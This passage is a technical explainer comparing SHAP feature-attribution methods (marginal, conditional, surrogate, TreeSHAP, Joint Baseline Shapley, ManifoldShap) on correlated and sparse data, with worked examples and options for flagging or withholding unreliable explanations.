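Zhao and colleagues give the example of a price listed in two currencies, with $x_1=2x_2$. The models $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ both equal $21x_2$ on every real row. For the row (2, 1), where the prediction is 21 and the average prediction is 0, marginal SHAP gives the features 20 and 1 under the first model, but 2 and 19 under the second. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 10.5 under both models, because each price determines the other.

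The same pattern appeared in explanations of 100 predictions from each of the two real datasets. The bike data contain the temperature and the "feels-like" temperature, which have a correlation of 0.99. Marginal and baseline SHAP gave the temperature far more credit than the feels-like temperature. The census data had weekly working time in both hours and minutes, and both methods gave all the credit to hours.

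Surrogate SHAP gave similar credit to the two temperatures. It also credited both hours and minutes, but unequally, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of structural bias. A shortage of matching rows is an unlikely cause, because the same rows match 40 hours and 2,400 minutes, so the empirical estimator would give both features identical credit. The difference more likely comes from how the surrogate was built or trained.

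Marginal SHAP's zero for minutes may describe the model correctly. A tree model needs to split on only one of two identical features, so the census model may never have used minutes. But the zero would still mislead someone who wanted to learn which facts about a person help predict income.

The other drawback is that both methods run the model on artificial rows, some of them impossible, such as a 20-year-old bank client with 25 years of work experience. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize unrealistic rows, and it flagged a large share of the rows each method creates.

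| How the method fills in unknown features | Flagged on Bike Sharing | Flagged on Census Income |
|---|---|---|
| From other rows (marginal SHAP) | 54% | 45% |
| From one fixed row (baseline SHAP) | 67% | 76% |
| Each from its own distribution | 76% | 69% |
| Each from a uniform distribution | 87% | 90% |

Some real rows probably also fall below the classifier's threshold, so each percentage may include false positives. The percentages don't measure the error in the SHAP values, because that error also depends on the model's outputs for impossible rows. A model that adds up its features gives sensible outputs for such rows, but a flexible model may return almost anything.

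Another weakness of baseline SHAP is that it gives zero credit to any feature with the same value in the explained row and the baseline row, even one the model depends on heavily, because revealing that feature changes nothing.

Another way to reduce the problem of sparse data is TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models that uses the model's own tree to determine which cases count as similar. If the tree splits $x_1$ at 10 and the known value is 8, TreeSHAP averages over everything below 10, not just over rows close to 8. A feature the tree never splits on gets no credit. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, TreeSHAP also gave all the credit for working time to hours, and they consider the method usually under-informative.

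### When the data lie on a thin surface

Related features can make marginal SHAP uninformative about the model's behavior on real data. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which model produced a known prediction. More precisely, the set of models that fit both the prediction and the explanation must be less able to fit random labels than the set of all models that fit the prediction. Zhao and colleagues use "over-informative" and "under-informative" in a different sense.

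They prove that marginal SHAP can fail this test when all the data lie on the diagonal of a square, so that the two features are always equal. In a smaller example, both features are low or both are high, with equal probability, and the model returns 1 for low and −1 for high. One model could do this using only $x_1$ and another using only $x_2$. For a low row, marginal SHAP gives all the credit to $x_1$ under the first model and to $x_2$ under the second. Other models that agree on the real rows can produce any split in between. The split depends entirely on what the model returns when one feature is low and the other is high, which never happens in the data.

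This result isn't a reason to prefer a surrogate, because the conditional SHAP explanation in the same example is also uninformative by this definition. It always gives each feature half a point, which anyone who knows the prediction and the average can work out in advance.

Günther and colleagues also prove that marginal SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the data fill the whole space. The SHAP values for a row depend only on the average prediction and on the model's output for inputs that share at least one feature value with that row. A deep enough tree can match that average and those outputs while predicting almost anything for other inputs. Marginal SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. The proofs assume that SHAP values are calculated exactly, so collecting more rows would not remove the limitation, but choosing a simpler model could.

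### Joint Baseline Shapley

Two methods try to combine the strengths of marginal and conditional SHAP, mainly to stop people from manipulating explanations by changing a model where data are scarce. Yeh and colleagues proposed the first, Joint Baseline Shapley. It replaces the unknown features with those of a baseline row $x'$ and multiplies the prediction by the density $p$ of the data at that point:

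$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

The method gives little weight to predictions for implausible combinations of features. It needs an estimate of how common each combination is, but not a conditional expectation.

Yeh and colleagues derive the formula from seven axioms:

- The value function is linear in the model and in the density.
- It treats two features alike if the model, the density, the row and the baseline all do.
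- A feature adds nothing if neither the model nor the density depends on it.
- The value of the empty coalition depends only on the prediction and density at the baseline.
- The values of the full and empty coalitions differ by the difference in prediction times density between the row and the baseline.
- A coalition's value depends only on inputs that keep its known features fixed.
- Changing the model where data are scarce has only a limited effect on the value.

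The product of prediction and density is provably the only value function that satisfies all seven axioms. The third axiom rules out credit for a feature only if neither the prediction nor the density depends on it. It therefore doesn't rule out credit for a noise feature with rare values, because that feature affects the density.

The outlier at (5, 1) shows the consequence. With the model $10x_2$, a baseline of (0, 0) and the exact normal density, the coalition values are:

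| Known features | Prediction | Density | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.159 | 0 |
| $x_1=5$ | 0 | 0.0000006 | 0 |
| $x_2=1$ | 10 | 0.097 | 0.97 |
| Both | 10 | 0.0000004 | 0.000004 |

The noise feature gets −0.48 and $x_2$ gets 0.48. Revealing $x_1$ doesn't change the prediction, but it makes the row so improbable that the product falls almost to zero.

The same calculation for Yeh and colleagues' row, (3, −3, 10), gives the irrelevant feature twice as much credit as each useful feature, with the opposite sign. But in their simulation the method gave that feature little importance, so their result may have depended on the baseline or on how they estimated the density.

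Taufiq and colleagues object that the method explains the product of prediction and density instead of the model. They give the example of two independent standard normal features and the model $f=e^{x_1^2/2}$, which ignores $x_2$. Multiplying by the density gives

$$e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

The feature that the model uses has disappeared from the product. It gets no credit, and the noise feature gets all of it.

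Yeh and colleagues' results on images fit this objection. They removed the pixels with the most credit first and measured how quickly the prediction and the prediction times density fell. Lower scores mean a faster fall. For prediction times density, Joint Baseline Shapley scored best, with 0.207 against 0.270 for baseline SHAP and 0.348 for surrogate SHAP. For the prediction itself, baseline SHAP scored best with 0.504, followed by Joint Baseline Shapley with 0.549 and surrogate SHAP with 0.556. Joint Baseline Shapley needed 74 seconds of training, compared with almost 50 minutes for the surrogate.

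### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues' alternative, ManifoldShap, uses the density only to decide which artificial rows to keep. In its simplest form, it fills in unknown features from other rows, as marginal SHAP does, but averages only over the results that fall inside a chosen region $Z$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr].$$

The region might be the smallest that contains 99.9% of the data. Given a classifier that identifies points in the region, the method takes little more computation than marginal SHAP.

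One experiment compared four methods on two normally distributed features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.85. The model returned $x_1$ and ignored $x_2$. The table shows how often each method gave $x_2$ more credit than $x_1$ over 500 rows.

| Method | Unused feature ranked first |
|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% |
| Joint Baseline Shapley, averaged over many baselines | about 20% |
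| Conditional SHAP | more than 30% |

The figure for conditional SHAP isn't evidence of an estimation error. Taufiq and colleagues calculated those values from the exact conditional distributions, without a surrogate, and the unused feature was strongly correlated with the used one. With a correlation of $\rho$, the correct conditional credits are

$$\phi_1=x_1-\frac{\rho x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

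The unused feature ranks first whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $\rho x_2$. For normal features, this happens with probability $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 32% at a correlation of 0.85 and zero when the features are independent. Taufiq and colleagues call the credit misleading because they want to measure each input's causal effect on the model's output. Their experiment does not test how a surrogate handles a noise feature.

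The 4% for ManifoldShap is a side effect of restricting the region. "Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values" proves that an unused feature gets exactly zero if the region is a box (the limits on one feature don't depend on the others) and the unused feature always stays within its own limits. The region that real data occupy is rarely a box.

With two independent standard normal features, 99.9% of the data lie in a disc of radius 3.7 around the origin. Suppose the model is $x_2^2$ and the row to be explained is (3.5, 1). Within the disc, fixing $x_1$ at 3.5 restricts $x_2$ to within about 1.25 of zero. This lowers the average prediction from 0.99 to 0.42, so $x_1$ gets a SHAP value of −0.29 although it has no effect on the prediction. The value for $x_2$ is about 0.29 too high.

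A greater difficulty for sparse data is that ManifoldShap is defined only for rows inside the region. The outlier at (5, 1) is 5.1 from the center, so it falls outside a disc of radius 3.7 and has no ManifoldShap value. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the noise feature took a rare value in 0.1% of rows, and a region containing 99.9% of the data could exclude many of those rows. The analyst can enlarge the region to include them, but this brings ManifoldShap closer to marginal SHAP.

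### Flagging, widening or withholding an explanation

If none of these remedies is suitable, the analyst can keep the surrogate and tell readers how little data supports the explanation. The mildest option is a flag such as "based on 15 similar cases", where 15 is the smallest number of similar cases for any coalition that includes the suspect feature.

A margin of error is more useful. Doubling the typical error in a noise feature's credit for a new case, $\sigma/(2\sqrt k)$, gives a rough 95% margin of

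$$\pm\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt k}.$$

With a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is ±10 for one nearby row, ±2.6 for 15 and ±1 for 100. If a row is in the surrogate's training data, the analyst should first refit the surrogate without it. The margin doesn't include structural bias.

The analyst can also report the marginal value next to the surrogate's. For the outlier, readers would see a marginal value of 0 points and a surrogate value of 5 points for $x_1$, with a note that the difference depends on a single row.

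Günther and colleagues suggest reporting an explanation's stability as a distance $r$ around the case and a number $\delta$ such that, for any two inputs within $r$ of the case, the explanations differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between the inputs. They prove that reporting these values makes gradient explanations, which show how the output responds to small changes in each input, informative for a broad class of smooth models. They don't prove this for SHAP, and a stable explanation can still be wrong.

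When the margin is larger than the credits, withholding the explanation may be best. Removing only the suspect feature isn't enough, because its undeserved credit came from the others. In the outlier example, deleting the 5 points for $x_1$ would leave $x_2$ with 5 instead of 10. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) goes further and advises against such explanations even when the calculation is accurate, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

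Withholding explanations mostly affects people with unusual characteristics, who may have the most reason to ask for them. Some may have a legal right to an explanation, for example under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods for explaining single predictions would be appropriate under that law without additional information. A company that withholds the surrogate's explanation could still provide marginal SHAP values if it makes clear that they show which inputs the model uses, not which facts about the person carry information.
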